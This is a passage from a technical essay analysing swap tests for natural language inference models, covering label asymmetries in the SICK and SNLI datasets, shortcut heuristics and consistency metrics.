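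Annotation errors could raise or lower the figure. In *Textual Inference* (2017), Kalouli, Real and de Paiva checked all 1,513 one-way entailments by hand and judged 178 wrong. They attributed 148 of these to plain mistakes. Others had ungrammatical or ambiguous sentences, and four involved adjectives like *cartoon*.

Kalouli, Hu and colleagues (2022) report in *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies* that annotators also often marked an entailment in both directions when it held in only one, so SICK probably contains more one-way entailments than are labeled as such. The right label can also depend on how strictly people read the sentences. In one of the paper's examples, the premise is *The woman is cutting a tomato* and the hypothesis is *The woman is slicing a tomato*. Read strictly, the pair is neutral, since she could be cutting the tomato into squares, and it becomes an entailment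 when swapped. But most people would probably accept that she is slicing it, which makes the pair an entailment in both orders.

SICK also contains pairs of unrelated sentences, which its creators made by combining sentences from different pairs at random. These are nearly always neutral in both orders, so they lower the share of labels that change. Annotators rated how closely the sentences in each pair were related on a scale from 1 to 5, and 922 neutral pairs scored between 1 and 2. The share changes as follows under different assumptions:

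| Assumption | Neutral judgements that become entailments |
|---|---|
| The labels are correct as collected | 12.5% |
| The 178 disputed one-way entailments are neutral in both orders | 10.9% |
| The 922 least related neutral pairs are neutral in both orders and do not count | 14.8% |
| All 1,300 mutual entailments are really one-way | 21.0% |

The last row is an upper limit rather than a likely value, because many of SICK's mutual entailments are real paraphrases. All of these figures support Wang and colleagues' claim that most neutral pairs do not become entailments when swapped. They also expected a model that understands the sentences to perform roughly as well on neutral pairs after the swap, but that does not follow. On data like SICK's, a model that answered every neutral pair correctly in both orders would still lose about 12.5 points, because some of those pairs become entailments.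 The six models lost between 7.0 and 19.8 points.

### Why SNLI could be different

SICK's share depends partly on how the dataset was built. For instance, its creators changed *The turtle is following the fish* to *The turtle is following the red fish* and paired the two sentences. Each pair made this way is a one-way entailment by design, so adding adjectives more often would have raised the share.

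SNLI's workers followed no such rules, but they had to write something that might be true, which encourages added detail. SNLI also lacks the random pairs that lower SICK's share, because its workers wrote each hypothesis in response to a premise. Both differences suggest a higher share in SNLI.

Sentence length suggests a lower figure. SNLI's hypotheses are on average about six words shorter than its premises. To entail its premise, a neutral hypothesis must keep all of the premise's information and also add something new, which few people can do in so much less space. Bowman and colleagues observed that the two sentences often differ considerably in structure, so workers were not simply copying the premise and adding a phrase. *I bought books* is an unusual premise because it is so short that almost any sentence about buying particular books entails it.

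SNLI's reliance on common sense complicates this, since a reader can infer some of what a short hypothesis leaves out. For example, the hypothesis *Two greyhounds are racing across a meadow* never mentions the dogs, running or field in the premise *Two dogs are running through a field*, but it entails all three.

The difference in length is probably the strongest of these influences, so SNLI's share may well be below SICK's. Within SNLI, the share is likely to be highest for the shortest premises. Checking this would require labels for the swapped pairs themselves.

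### Two ways to repair the test

One remedy is to have people label the swapped neutral pairs. If they treat the two sentences as describing the same scene in both orders, they only need to choose between entailment and neutral, because swapping cannot turn a neutral pair into a contradiction. They would change the label for the pairs about books to entailment, since someone who bought five books must have bought books. The test could then score answers on every swapped neutral pair against the correct label.

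This work is slow and needs more than one opinion per pair. When Bowman and colleagues collected extra labels for part of SNLI, the majority label differed from the original author's on 6.8% of the pairs. Experts disagree too. Kalouli and colleagues had earlier changed 409 of SICK's labels. When two members of Hu and colleagues' team checked these changes, they gave the same label in only 246 cases.

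*Curing the SICK* shows how much work careful labelling takes. Five researchers spent two years labelling 3,138 pairs by hand, after practising on 345 pairs and agreeing on how to handle 15 kinds of difficulty. They still concluded that a single label was not adequate for every pair.

For the rest of SICK, Kalouli and colleagues used five systems that look for a logical proof that one sentence entails or contradicts the other. At least three systems found the same relation in 2,579 pairs, and that relation matched SICK's human label in 2,537 of them. Such systems could find many of the neutral pairs that become entailments when swapped. They would also miss some, because most of them label a pair "neutral" whenever they fail to find a proof. All five labelled 5,344 pairs neutral, but people had labelled 719 of those as entailments.

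A language model could check the pairs one claim at a time. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) splits SNLI's hypotheses into single claims and has models judge each one against the premise. For a swapped pair, the same method would split the original caption into claims, such as that the dog is brown, that it is running and that the ground is snowy. The pair is an entailment only if the original hypothesis, now the premise, guarantees every claim. However, the models in that study sometimes had trouble with inferences as simple as *man* to *person*. Using one model's answers to mark another would also repeat the weakness in Wang and colleagues' defence.

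Labelling a random sample would take much less work. If about one neutral pair in eight changes its label, 400 pairs would be enough to estimate the share to within about three percentage points, ignoring labelling errors. The estimate would show how large a drop to expect from a model that reasons correctly, but not which of its answers were right.

The other remedy, which needs no new labels, is to require only that a neutral pair does not become a contradiction when swapped. This is one of Minervini and Riedel's rules, and it holds whenever both sentences describe something possible. A model could then answer either "entailment" or "neutral" for the swapped pairs about books. Wang and colleagues' error lists would no longer include the neutral pairs that models had called entailments, but would still include those they had called contradictions, which made up between 18% and 25% of each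 list.

The weaker rule misses some mistakes. A model can call every swapped neutral pair, including the one about the hungry dog, an entailment and still pass. A model that never answers "contradiction" also passes, so the test has to include the model's results on contradiction pairs.

The rule also depends on the boundary between contradiction and neutral, which Kalouli and colleagues found surprisingly hard for annotators to judge. In SICK, 603 of the 12,100 neutral judgements, about 5%, became contradictions when other people judged the sentences in the opposite order ("Do people label contradictions symmetrically?").

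## Do people label contradictions symmetrically?

The people who labelled SICK often gave different answers when the two captions were swapped, although order should not matter if both captions cannot be true together. In *Correcting Contradictions* (2017), Kalouli, Real and de Paiva found that 611 of 9,840 pairs were contradictions in one order only. In 327 of them, sentence A contradicts sentence B but B is neutral towards A, and in 276 the reverse is true. In the other eight, A entails B but B contradicts A.

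These pairs are only 6% of the corpus, but they make up 30% of the pairs labelled as a contradiction in at least one order. The other 1,424 are contradictions in both orders. Counting each order separately gives 3,459 contradiction judgements, and 2,848 (82.3%) have a matching judgement in the other order. A model that reproduced SICK's labels perfectly in both orders would therefore lose 17.7 points on swapped contradictions if a test marked it by the labels from the original order. That equals the largest drop on contradictions among the six models Wang and colleagues tested, although they used SNLI, where workers had clearer instructions.

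### How a contradiction becomes one-sided

Because a different group of five people judged each order, nobody had a chance to notice that the two labels conflicted.

Two such groups can disagree even if every member treats contradiction as symmetric. Suppose 70% of all annotators would call a pair a contradiction in either order, and the other 30% would call it neutral. A group of five then has an 84% chance of a majority for contradiction, and two groups have a 27% chance of reaching different majorities. If 90% would call the pair a contradiction, the chance of different majorities is below 2%. One-sided labels should therefore be common among borderline pairs and rare among clear ones.

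Some people judge the two orders differently, though. For *Explaining Simple Natural Language Inference* (2019), Kalouli, Buis and colleagues gave twelve graduate students 24 SICK pairs in both orders. In one pair, the first sentence described a white dog standing on a grassy hill, and the second described a dog standing on the side of a mountain. Four students called this a contradiction, five neutral and three an entailment. In the opposite order, two students chose contradiction and ten neutral, so at least two saw a contradiction in the first order but not in the second.

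One order can also be harder to judge. All twelve students agreed that a dog sprinting in the water entails a dog running in the water. In the opposite order, they had to decide whether *running* was close enough to *sprinting*, and nine chose neutral while three chose entailment. The full experiment covered 224 pairs, with three students judging each order. For pairs where the researchers considered one order harder, agreement averaged 58% in that order and 81% in the other.

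### What was wrong with the 611 pairs

Kalouli and colleagues found four kinds of problem in SICK's one-sided contradictions. They did not report how many pairs had each kind, because many pairs had more than one.

Some sentences are ungrammatical, such as one that ends with *there is no person standing behind*. A reader could repair it by adding *it*, which denies only that someone is behind the dog, or by removing *behind*, which denies that anyone is standing at all. Other sentences make no sense, such as one about a motorcycle that is "riding standing up on the seat of the vehicle", where the word *driver* may be missing. If annotators repair a sentence in different ways, they are judging different pairs.

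Other labels look like plain mistakes. The pair *The blond girl is dancing behind the sound equipment* and *The blond girl is dancing in front of the sound equipment* is labeled a contradiction in one order but neutral in the other. Both sentences are about *the blond girl*, so they should contradict each other in either order. Kalouli and colleagues suggest that some annotators may have imagined two observers looking from different sides. Different ideas of what counts as huge may explain a similar mismatch in a pair where a dog carries a small stick in one sentence and a huge one in the other.

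The researchers could leave such pairs out of their cleaned corpus. The other 520 were harder to correct, mainly because it was unclear whether the two sentences in a pair referred to the same person or event.

### One boy or two?

One of these pairs is *A fearful little boy is on a climbing wall* and *A fearful little boy is on the ground*. The right label depends on how many boys there are:

- If there may be two boys, the sentences are ∃x(Boy(x) ∧ Wall(x)) and ∃y(Boy(y) ∧ Ground(y)), where ∃ means "there is". Both can be true, so the pair is neutral.
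- If both sentences are about one boy, b, they require Wall(b) and Ground(b) at the same moment. Both cannot be true, so the pair is a contradiction.

The label differs between the two orders only when readers assume one boy in one order and two in the other. This could easily happen in SICK, because its annotators had no instructions about reference and did not know that the sentences came from captions. Captions usually introduce a person with *a*, so pairing two captions often produces two sentences about *a boy*.

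Entailment depends less than contradiction on whether two sentences describe the same event, as de Marneffe, Rafferty and Manning (2008) explain in *Finding Contradictions in Text*. If the premise doesn't support the hypothesis, there is no entailment, whether or not the events match. But a system that looks for contradictions has to distinguish a 25-mile-wide moon of Pluto from Titan, or it will report a conflict between their diameters. Removing pairs that seemed to be about different events raised their system's precision from 55.1% to 61.9% and lowered recall only from 32.9% to 31.7%. Judging some pairs still requires knowledge of the world. Two reports of soldiers killed in Iraq may describe separate attacks, but two reports of President Kennedy's assassination must describe the same event.

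When designing SNLI, Bowman and colleagues rejected a rule that two sentences never describe the same event, because then only very broad claims could produce contradictions. They also rejected a rule that two sentences always describe the same event, because then *Ruth Bader Ginsburg was appointed to the US Supreme Court* would contradict *I had a sandwich for lunch today*. Asking for two captions of one photo made a general rule unnecessary. A worker who reads *A dog is lying in the grass* can assume that this dog is the main thing in the photo, and probably the only dog, and write a false caption about it. This assumption applies equally to both sentences, so contradictions that depend on it should remain contradictions when the sentences are swapped.

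It also creates some odd contradiction labels. In one SNLI pair labeled a contradiction, the premise describes a boy carrying a ball through a field of flowers, and the hypothesis is *dog in pool*. Kalouli and colleagues (2019) argue that the pair should be neutral because the sentences share no person, animal or event. The contradiction label is defensible if both captions must describe the main content of the same photo. A swap test can use either rule, as long as it applies the same one in both orders.

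That is difficult in practice. The students in that study also had to imagine a photo, and their guidelines told them to treat matching people and events as the same. Some still labelled a sentence about two fighting sumo wrestlers and one about a man on a water toy as a contradiction, although the researchers had meant such pairs to be neutral. Agreement averaged 62% on pairs where it was hard to assume a shared person or event, and 77% on the others.

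Later datasets have also adopted the one-scene assumption. In *Compositional Evaluation on Japanese Textual Entailment and Similarity*, Yanaka and Mineshima (2022) told the annotators of their Japanese version of SICK that both sentences described the same situation or event. The Japanese version has 1,620 contradictions, compared with 1,459 in the English original. The instruction may have contributed to the increase, but the language and the annotators also changed.

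### "A man" and "the man"

Even when two sentences describe the same photo, their order can affect who they seem to be about. SNLI pairs the premise *A man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country* with the hypothesis *The man is sleeping*. All five annotators called this a contradiction, because *the man* refers to the man in the premise.

After the swap, the second sentence begins with *A man*, which usually introduces someone new. A reader may imagine one man sleeping while another inspects a uniform, and label the pair neutral. The one-scene assumption doesn't rule this out, because a photo can show two men.

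The choice of articles therefore affects which pairs are safe to swap:

| First sentence | Second sentence | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| A man … | The man … | one man |
| The man … | A man … | possibly two men |
| A man … | A man … | one man or two |
| The man … | The man … | one man |

Swapping exchanges the first two rows and leaves the other two unchanged. One remedy would be to move the articles as well, giving *A man is sleeping* followed by *The man inspects the uniform …*. This keeps both sentences about one man, but it changes their wording as well as their order. References of this kind cause some of the errors that later models make on swapped pairs ("Do later models respect the symmetry?").

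### The repair and its cost

To correct SICK, Kalouli and colleagues ignored the difference between *a* and *the* and assumed that both sentences in a pair were about the same people and events. The two little boys are then treated as one boy, so the pair is a contradiction in both orders.

They required each sentence to describe a single action or state and the two sentences to be reasonably close in meaning. *A man is getting off the car* and *A man is getting into a car* meet both conditions, so they contradict each other. *There is no man singing and playing the guitar* and *A man is playing a guitar* fail the first condition because the first sentence mentions two actions. The pair is neutral, since a man could be playing without singing.

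The method changes what the sentences naturally mean. According to the 2019 study, ignoring articles would be unnatural for consecutive sentences in a text. Pairs that fail the conditions are labeled neutral even if some annotators saw a conflict, and nobody can say exactly how close in meaning the sentences must be. The researchers had to label some pairs together first to make sure they agreed.

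The alternatives also had drawbacks. Taking every *a* literally would have made most of the pairs neutral, leaving few contradictions except those where one sentence denies that anyone is doing something. Changing *a* to *the* would have produced a different corpus. For future datasets, they suggested showing annotators the photo, or asking people to complete a caption that begins *The woman is …*, to make clear who the sentence is about.

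A corpus repaired in this way is more useful for testing models, but it can't show that people label contradictions symmetrically, because the researchers changed the labels that weren't symmetric.

### Unlikely together, or unlikely given the premise?

People may also differ in what they mean by a contradiction. De Marneffe and colleagues found the strict logical definition too narrow for practical use, so they counted two sentences as contradictory if they were "extremely unlikely to be true simultaneously". By this definition, *Sally sold a boat to John* contradicts *John sold a boat to Sally*, although each could have sold the other a boat. The definition is symmetric, because the probability that P and H are both true doesn't depend on which comes first.

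An annotator who reads the premise first may instead ask how likely the hypothesis is, given the premise. The Recognising Textual Entailment challenges, a series of competitions that began in 2005, used a similar definition of entailment, in which a person reading the first text would infer that the second was most likely true. The corresponding definition of contradiction, "very unlikely given the premise", is not symmetric.

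Suppose that a collection has 10,000 photos. In 5,000 of them someone is outdoors, in 100 someone is juggling, and in 50 both are true. Let P be *Someone is outdoors* and H be *Someone is juggling*:

- p(P) = 0.5, p(H) = 0.01 and p(P and H) = 0.005
- p(H given P) = 0.005 / 0.5 = 0.01
- p(P given H) = 0.005 / 0.01 = 0.5

If "very unlikely" means below 2%, the pair is a contradiction when P is the premise, but not when H is. The two conditional probabilities differ by the same factor as the probabilities of the sentences, which is 50 here. The conditional probabilities are equal only if the sentences are equally likely, or if the sentences can never both be true, which makes both conditional probabilities zero.

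Hardly anyone would call this pair a contradiction, since juggling and being outdoors don't conflict. Taken literally, though, the joint definition has the same problem. The probability that both sentences are true is only 0.5%, simply because juggling is rare, so the pair would count as a contradiction in both orders. A symmetric definition can still be a bad one. It works better to compare the joint probability with what it would be if the sentences had nothing to do with each other:

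p(P and H) / (p(P) × p(H)) = 0.005 / (0.5 × 0.01) = 1

A value of 1 means that neither sentence makes the other less likely. The value falls towards 0 as the conflict grows, and is the same whichever sentence comes first.

Annotators may label a hypothesis a contradiction because it would be surprising after the premise, even if the same two sentences would not be surprising in the reverse order. SNLI's instructions discourage such labels by requiring a caption that is "definitely" false, not merely unlikely.

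### Strict logic and common sense

In *Curing the SICK*, Kalouli and colleagues suggest another reason for SICK's one-sided contradictions. Some annotators may have judged a pair by strict logic and others by common sense. Their example is *The man is painting* and *The man is drawing*. They consider this a contradiction by strict logic, because he can't be doing both to the same picture at the same moment. By common sense it could be an entailment, because many people use the two words interchangeably. If most annotators for one order used strict logic and most for the other used common sense, the labels would conflict. This would fit the eight pairs labeled as entailment in one order and contradiction in the other.

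When they relabelled SICK, they therefore allowed each pair one label for logic and another for common sense. The two labels differed for 307 of the 3,138 pairs they labelled by hand, mostly over whether the pair was an entailment or neutral. Common sense gave 155 more entailments than logic, but only 22 more contradictions. They also asked crowd workers to label 100 MultiNLI pairs on which the original annotators had disagreed, once as a judge would and once as a person on the street would. The majority label changed from neutral to entailment for 38 pairs, but from neutral to contradiction for only two. The difference between logic and common sense is therefore unlikely to explain most of the 603 pairs that are a contradiction in one order and neutral in the other.

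Assumptions about reference probably matter more. Under the new guidelines, the two sentences counted as describing the same people or events where this was plausible, and 699 previously neutral pairs became contradictions even by strict logic. In one pair, a man, a woman and two girls are walking on the beach in the first sentence and sitting on it in the second. The same people can't do both at once, but the original annotators may have imagined them taking breaks.

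Many of the 699 may be the one-sided pairs, because SICK gives each pair a single official label, which appears to be neutral for those pairs. The 4,992 pairs that are neutral in both orders and the 603 that are neutral in only one total 5,595, close to the 5,611 neutral pairs that Yanaka and Mineshima counted in the published corpus.

Even the experts changed their minds about some cases. Their first guidelines labeled *A woman is walking* and *A woman is dancing* neutral, because she might walk during the dance, but the final guidelines label the pair a contradiction.

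### Which human labels can a swap test use?

Better instructions make labels more reliable, but they don't settle the difficult pairs. For *Annotation Difficulties in Natural Language Inference*, Kalouli, Real and colleagues gave nine students 100 pairs from SICK and SNLI, half of which the researchers expected to be controversial. Three students received SNLI's instructions, three received guidelines that also dealt with reference, and three received only a short definition of each label. Average agreement was as follows:

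| Instructions | Clear pairs | Controversial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Short definitions only | 51% | 39% |
| SNLI's instructions | 72% | 52% |
| Guidelines on reference | 77% | 53% |

People agree most when one sentence plainly negates the other. In the 2019 study, agreement was about 90% when one sentence contained a negation and about 71% when neither did. Simple rules can find many of these contradictions. In *WordNet for “Easy” Textual Inferences*, Kalouli, Real and de Paiva used a program to compare SICK sentences that differed by at most one word each, ignoring *a* and *the*. They confirmed 1,100 contradictions. About 200 came from pairs of opposites in the dictionary WordNet, and most of the others came from rules for words such as *not*, *no* and opposite prepositions.

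If both sentences are about the same thing, these labels are reliable in either order. However, a model can get the pairs with negation right in either order just by reacting to *not* or *no*. The pairs of opposites are fewer but make a better test, because neither word necessarily signals a contradiction on its own.

For less obvious pairs, annotators could instead judge whether both sentences could be true of the same people at the same moment, which doesn't depend on order. If the answer is clearly no, the pair is a contradiction in both orders, and nobody needs to label it twice. Showing half the annotators the sentences in reverse order would reveal whether order still affects their answers. If the annotators remain divided, the test shouldn't count either label as a mistake.

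SNLI's existing labels are less reliable for swapped pairs because annotators saw each pair in only one order. The one-scene instruction probably makes the labels right for most swapped contradictions, but nobody has measured how often. A model that loses a few points on these pairs may only be treating *a man* as a second man, as a person might. Researchers would need to know how people label the same swapped pairs before attributing a larger drop to the model.

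## What accuracy pattern should a reasoning model show, and what would a pass or a fail prove?

Wang and colleagues expected accuracy against the original labels to show a "significant" drop on entailment pairs and stay "roughly the same" on the others. They gave no figures for either, so two people could disagree about whether the same scores were a pass.

An exact prediction needs two facts about the dataset:

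- e, the share of entailment pairs that are mutual entailments
- n, the share of neutral pairs that are reverse entailments

Suppose a model labels every pair correctly in both orders, and its answers after the swap are scored against the original labels. On entailment pairs, it still answers "entailment" when the entailment is mutual and answers "neutral" for the rest. Only the mutual pairs match the original label, so its accuracy is e, the fraction of entailment pairs that are mutual. Its accuracy on contradictions is 1. On neutral pairs, it answers "entailment" for the fraction n that are entailments in reverse, so its accuracy is 1 − n.

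With 1,000 pairs per label, e = 0.10 and n = 0.15, the model gives these answers:

| Old label | "Entailment" | "Contradiction" | "Neutral" | Accuracy by the old label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 100 | 0 | 900 | 10% |
| Contradiction | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 100% |
| Neutral | 150 | 0 | 850 | 85% |

This model makes no mistakes, yet its overall accuracy falls from 100% to 65%, so we can learn very little from a single accuracy figure for swapped pairs.

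Real models make mistakes, so suppose a model is right on 90% of pairs for each true label and splits its errors evenly between the two wrong answers. Of 1,000 pairs originally labeled entailment, suppose 100 are mutual entailments and the other 900 become neutral after the swap. The model calls 90 of the mutual entailments and 45 of the now-neutral pairs entailments, so its accuracy against the original label is 13.5%. The same calculation gives 90% on contradictions and 77.3% on neutral pairs.

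The expected drop on entailment depends heavily on the dataset. In SICK, 2,600 of the 4,121 entailment judgements were also entailments in the other order, so e is about 63% and a model that reproduced SICK's labels would lose only about 37 points of accuracy. In SNLI, e should be much smaller, because the short hypotheses rarely keep all the premise's information. One model in the study by Blanck and colleagues labelled 8.4% of swapped entailment pairs as entailments, which is a rough guide to e.

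The 100% for contradictions is also an ideal. If people would label a share c of the swapped contradictions differently, the expected score is 1 − c (see "Do people label contradictions symmetrically?").

### What shortcuts would score

A model that ignores the order of the two sentences gives the same answer after a swap, so its accuracy on entailment, contradiction and neutral pairs doesn't change. A reasoning model's accuracy would also hold steady on contradiction and neutral pairs, but it would collapse on entailment pairs. Wang and colleagues warned that a model with no drop on entailment has not shown that it is robust, and that the model or the data needs further investigation.

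Such a model may only be reacting to words like *nobody*, whichever sentence they are in. Or it may compare words fairly well, and detect that running rules out sitting, but be unable to represent the direction of an entailment. In either case, it gets a one-way entailment right in at most one of the two orders.

After the swap, a hypothesis-only model sees only the caption, so it gives the same answer to all three pairs that share a caption, and exactly one of their old labels matches that answer. If the model answers "entailment" for 20% of captions, "contradiction" for 20% and "neutral" for 60%, those percentages are its accuracies on pairs with those old labels. The three accuracies sum to 1 however the model divides its answers. The perfect model's accuracies sum to e + 1 + (1 − n), or 2 + e − n, which is 1.95 in the example.

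In SNLI the sum would be only approximately 1, because annotators sometimes overruled the original author, leaving some captions without one pair for each label.

The table compares these models, using the same e and n. The hypothesis-only model starts at 67%, the accuracy fastText reached on SNLI, and for simplicity this accuracy is assumed to be the same for each label.

| Model | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral | Sum after the swap |
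|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% → 10% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 85% | 1.95 |
| Right on 90% of pairs | 90% → 13.5% | 90% → 90% | 90% → 77.3% | 1.81 |
| Order-blind | 90% → 90% | 90% → 90% | 90% → 90% | 2.70 |
| Hypothesis-only | 67% → 20% | 67% → 20% | 67% → 60% | 1.00 |
| Always answers "neutral" | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 100% → 100% | 1.00 |

If a model's accuracies on contradiction and neutral pairs add up to more than 1, the swap test rules out that it relies on the hypothesis alone, because a hypothesis-only model can't exceed that sum. The perfect model's accuracies add up to 1.85. A higher sum isn't always better, though, since the order-blind model has the highest. A sum near 1 doesn't prove that a model ignores the premise, because random guessing gives the same result.

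### A simple rule that passes

It is much harder to rule out shortcuts that use both sentences. Consider this procedure:

1. If a word in one sentence is the opposite of a word in the other, answer "contradiction".
2. Otherwise, if at least two thirds of the shorter sentence's main words also occur in the longer one, and the hypothesis is no longer than the premise, answer "entailment".
3. Otherwise, answer "neutral".

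Here is what it does with the premise *An old man is sitting on a bench in the park*:

| Hypothesis | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| A man is sitting on a bench. | entailment | neutral |
| In the park, an old man is sitting on a bench. | entailment | entailment |
| A man is standing in the park. | contradiction | contradiction |
| A man is waiting for his wife. | neutral | neutral |
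| An old man is sitting on a bench in the park with his dog. | neutral | entailment |

All ten answers are correct if the sentences describe the same man at the same moment. The procedure uses only a list of opposites and two counts, but it gets even the mutual entailment and the reverse entailment right, so on pairs like these it would match the perfect model's pattern exactly.

The procedure fails when the same words describe different events. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen collected such cases, including *The doctors visited the lawyer* and *The lawyer visited the doctors*. Neither sentence entails the other, but the procedure returns "entailment" in both orders because the sentences have the same words and the same length.

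Trained networks have made this mistake too. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested four models trained on MultiNLI with HANS, a set of 30,000 template-generated pairs in which the hypothesis consists of words from the premise. The models were nearly always right when the premise entailed the hypothesis. When it did not, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, while guessing would have scored 50%. BERT, the strongest of the four, scored 0% on pairs whose hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object.

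MultiNLI has few examples that would teach these models not to rely on word overlap. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 training examples that fit the overlap rule and only 261 that break it. SNLI also has few exceptions. According to Gururangan and colleagues, the premise contains every word of the hypothesis in 8.8% of entailment pairs, but in only 0.2% of the others. A swap test on SNLI would therefore rarely catch a model that relies on overlap.

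The three-step procedure would not score well on SNLI as a whole, where most pairs are less tidy. Bowman and colleagues trained a classifier using only word overlap, a similar measure of shared phrases, and the difference in length, and it scored 50.4%. Adding the words themselves, and pairs of words or short phrases from the two sentences, raised this to 78.2%. A neural network can learn far more such associations than anyone could write down, so it could show the expected pattern with respectable accuracy without being able to make inferences in general.

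### How word pairs can imitate symmetry

A steady score can be misleading, as an experiment with single words shows. Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel (2018, *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models*) took 620 contradictions from SNLI with a word in the premise and its opposite in the hypothesis, such as *sunset* and *sunrise*. They swapped the two words and changed nothing else, so the pairs were still contradictions. DAM, a network that compares two sentences word by word, scored 94.6% both before and after the swap. It seemed to have learned that two opposites contradict each other in either order.

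But the training data already contained most of the exchanged word pairs in their new order, usually in contradictions. A model that simply predicted each word pair's most frequent training label could have scored 89%. DAM got only 20 of the 40 cases right where the training data never contained the word pair in its new order.

In a second version, the sentences differed only in the two words, as in *A soccer game occurring at sunset* and *A soccer game occurring at sunrise*. Exchanging the words has the same effect as exchanging the sentences, so this is a swap test with sentences of equal length. DAM's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 92.9%, which looks like a pass, but it again scored only 50% on word pairs that were new in that order.

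Sanchez Carmona and colleagues also tested whether the models responded to changes that should affect the label. One contradiction had the premise *An elderly woman sitting on a bench* and the hypothesis *A young mother sits down*. Replacing *young* with *aged* makes the pair neutral. In one set of such changes, ESIM gave 131 wrong answers on pairs whose label had changed, and 100 of these repeated its original answer. A model that doesn't respond to small changes will look stable as long as the right answer stays the same. Its score on contradictions should therefore be read alongside its answers on pairs whose label does change.

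### Why a drop on entailment proves little

Most of the labels that change in a swap test belong to entailment pairs. But a drop in accuracy on these pairs is weak evidence of reasoning, because almost any failure on swapped pairs causes one. If a model scored 88% before the swap, then could not interpret the swapped pairs and guessed at random, its accuracy would fall to about 33%, a drop of 55 points.

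Accuracy by the old label is not enough to judge a model, because it doesn't show which answer the model now gives. Suppose two models both fall to 10% on entailment pairs. One answers "neutral" for the other 90%, as the perfect model does in the example. The other answers "contradiction" for them, which is always wrong if both sentences describe something possible.

Wang and colleagues reported only accuracies in their main results, so readers can't tell these two cases apart. Their lists of common errors do separate the answers, but Wang and colleagues counted "neutral" as a mistake on swapped entailment pairs, although that is usually the right answer.

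### Why a failure is hard to interpret

A drop in accuracy on contradictions, or a large drop on neutral pairs, may be evidence against a model, but it could also mean that the label is wrong after the swap. A neutral pair may have become an entailment (see "When does a neutral pair stop being neutral?"), or people may no longer see a contradiction.

Even with correct labels, the model may be failing because the input is unfamiliar. Swapped hypotheses are much longer than those a model saw when training on SNLI, and less often complete sentences. Bowman and colleagues found that an automatic parser treated 89% of hypotheses as complete sentences, but only 74% of premises. Many of the remaining premises are caption-like fragments, such as *Two boys on a beach*. A model may be able to reason about short, complete hypotheses and still do badly on long fragments.

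This excuse is less convincing for large language models that answer from a prompt, because they were trained on text of many lengths and styles. It matters most for models trained only on SNLI or MultiNLI.

Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a way to separate unfamiliar input from a real inability. They trained ESIM and DAM on MultiNLI, measured how much accuracy they lost on a harder test set, and then continued the training with a few examples of the harder kind. There are three main outcomes:

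- The model recovers on the harder pairs and still does well on ordinary ones. The training data probably lacked variety.
- Neither score changes. The model itself probably can't handle the harder pairs.
- The score on ordinary pairs falls. The two datasets may reward different habits.

All three occurred. One test set added *and false is not true* to each hypothesis, which introduces the word *not* without changing the meaning. After training on 100 such examples, ESIM had recovered more than 90% of the accuracy it had lost, so it had only needed examples in which *not* doesn't signal a contradiction. By contrast, further training hardly helped either model with misspelled words.

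ESIM recovered completely on a numerical reasoning set after training on 100 examples, but it then did much worse on ordinary pairs. Liu and colleagues doubted that it had learned arithmetic so quickly, and found that three simple rules could score over 80% on this set. For example, 35% of the hypotheses contained *more than* or *less than*, and 95% of those were neutral.

Researchers could use the same method on a model that fails the swap test. They would train it briefly on a few hundred swapped pairs with corrected labels, then test it on other swapped pairs. If the model now did well on those and kept its accuracy on the original pairs, unfamiliar input would be the likely cause of the failure.

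The training sample should contain equal numbers of each label, because swapped pairs are unbalanced. In the example with 3,000 pairs, 250 are entailments after the swap, 1,000 are contradictions and 1,750 are neutral, so a model could improve just by learning to answer "neutral" more often. Liu and colleagues also warn that their method reveals little when one label dominates. Even with a balanced sample, the model might recover by learning a new shortcut, as ESIM probably did with numbers.

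### Consistent answers and correct answers

Consistency and accuracy are separate properties that can be confused in the swap test. A model is accurate if its answers match the correct labels, and consistent if its answers in the two orders can both be correct. A model that always answers "neutral" is perfectly consistent, but it is wrong about every entailment and every contradiction.

Researchers can measure consistency without any labels. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, required a model to answer "contradiction" in one order if and only if it does so in the other. They tested this rule on 100,000 pairs of image captions that nobody had labelled. BERT, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, gave these answers:

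| First order | "Entailment" in the other order | "Contradiction" in the other order | "Neutral" in the other order |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Entailment" | 4,649 | 1,491 | 14,708 |
| "Contradiction" | 1,508 | 10,712 | 6,459 |
| "Neutral" | 14,609 | 6,633 | 39,231 |

In 16,091 pairs, the model saw a contradiction in only one order. How bad that sounds depends on what the number is divided by:

- It is 16% of all pairs. Li and colleagues call this the global violation rate. A model can lower it just by rarely answering "contradiction".
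- It is 60% of the 26,803 pairs that the model called a contradiction in at least one order. This is the conditional violation rate.
- Of the 18,679 pairs that the model called contradictions in the first order, it changed its answer on 7,967, or 43%. This figure is the closest to what a swap test measures.

Researchers who report only one of these rates should say which. The model was about 90% accurate on SNLI's own test pairs, so high accuracy in one order doesn't guarantee consistency across both. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because the captions came from a different collection and Li and colleagues paired them at random within a topic.

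Equal accuracy in both orders doesn't guarantee consistency either. If a model gets 80% of contradictions right before the swap and 80% right after it, it could get anywhere from 60% to 80% right in both orders. In the worst case, its answers change on 40% of the pairs, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right.

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models a list of facts such as *Amy is in front of Bob* and asked whether one person was in front of another. They then asked the same question after reversing the wording of some of the facts, as in *Bob is behind Amy*. GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% on the original version and 72.0% on the rewritten one, and the difference was not significant. But it answered both versions correctly for only 54.6% of the questions. It got both wrong for 12.6%, and got one right and the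 other wrong for 32.9%.

Jiang and Zhai therefore report those three shares together, and a swap test could do the same for contradictions. Their questions had only two possible answers, so a model that was wrong twice had given the same answer twice. With three labels, a model could give two different wrong answers, so "both wrong" would no longer mean that the model was consistent.

They also point out that a limited set of questions can reveal failures but can't prove that a model has a general ability, and that the answers alone don't show where its reasoning went wrong. Both limits apply to the swap test.

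### A better protocol

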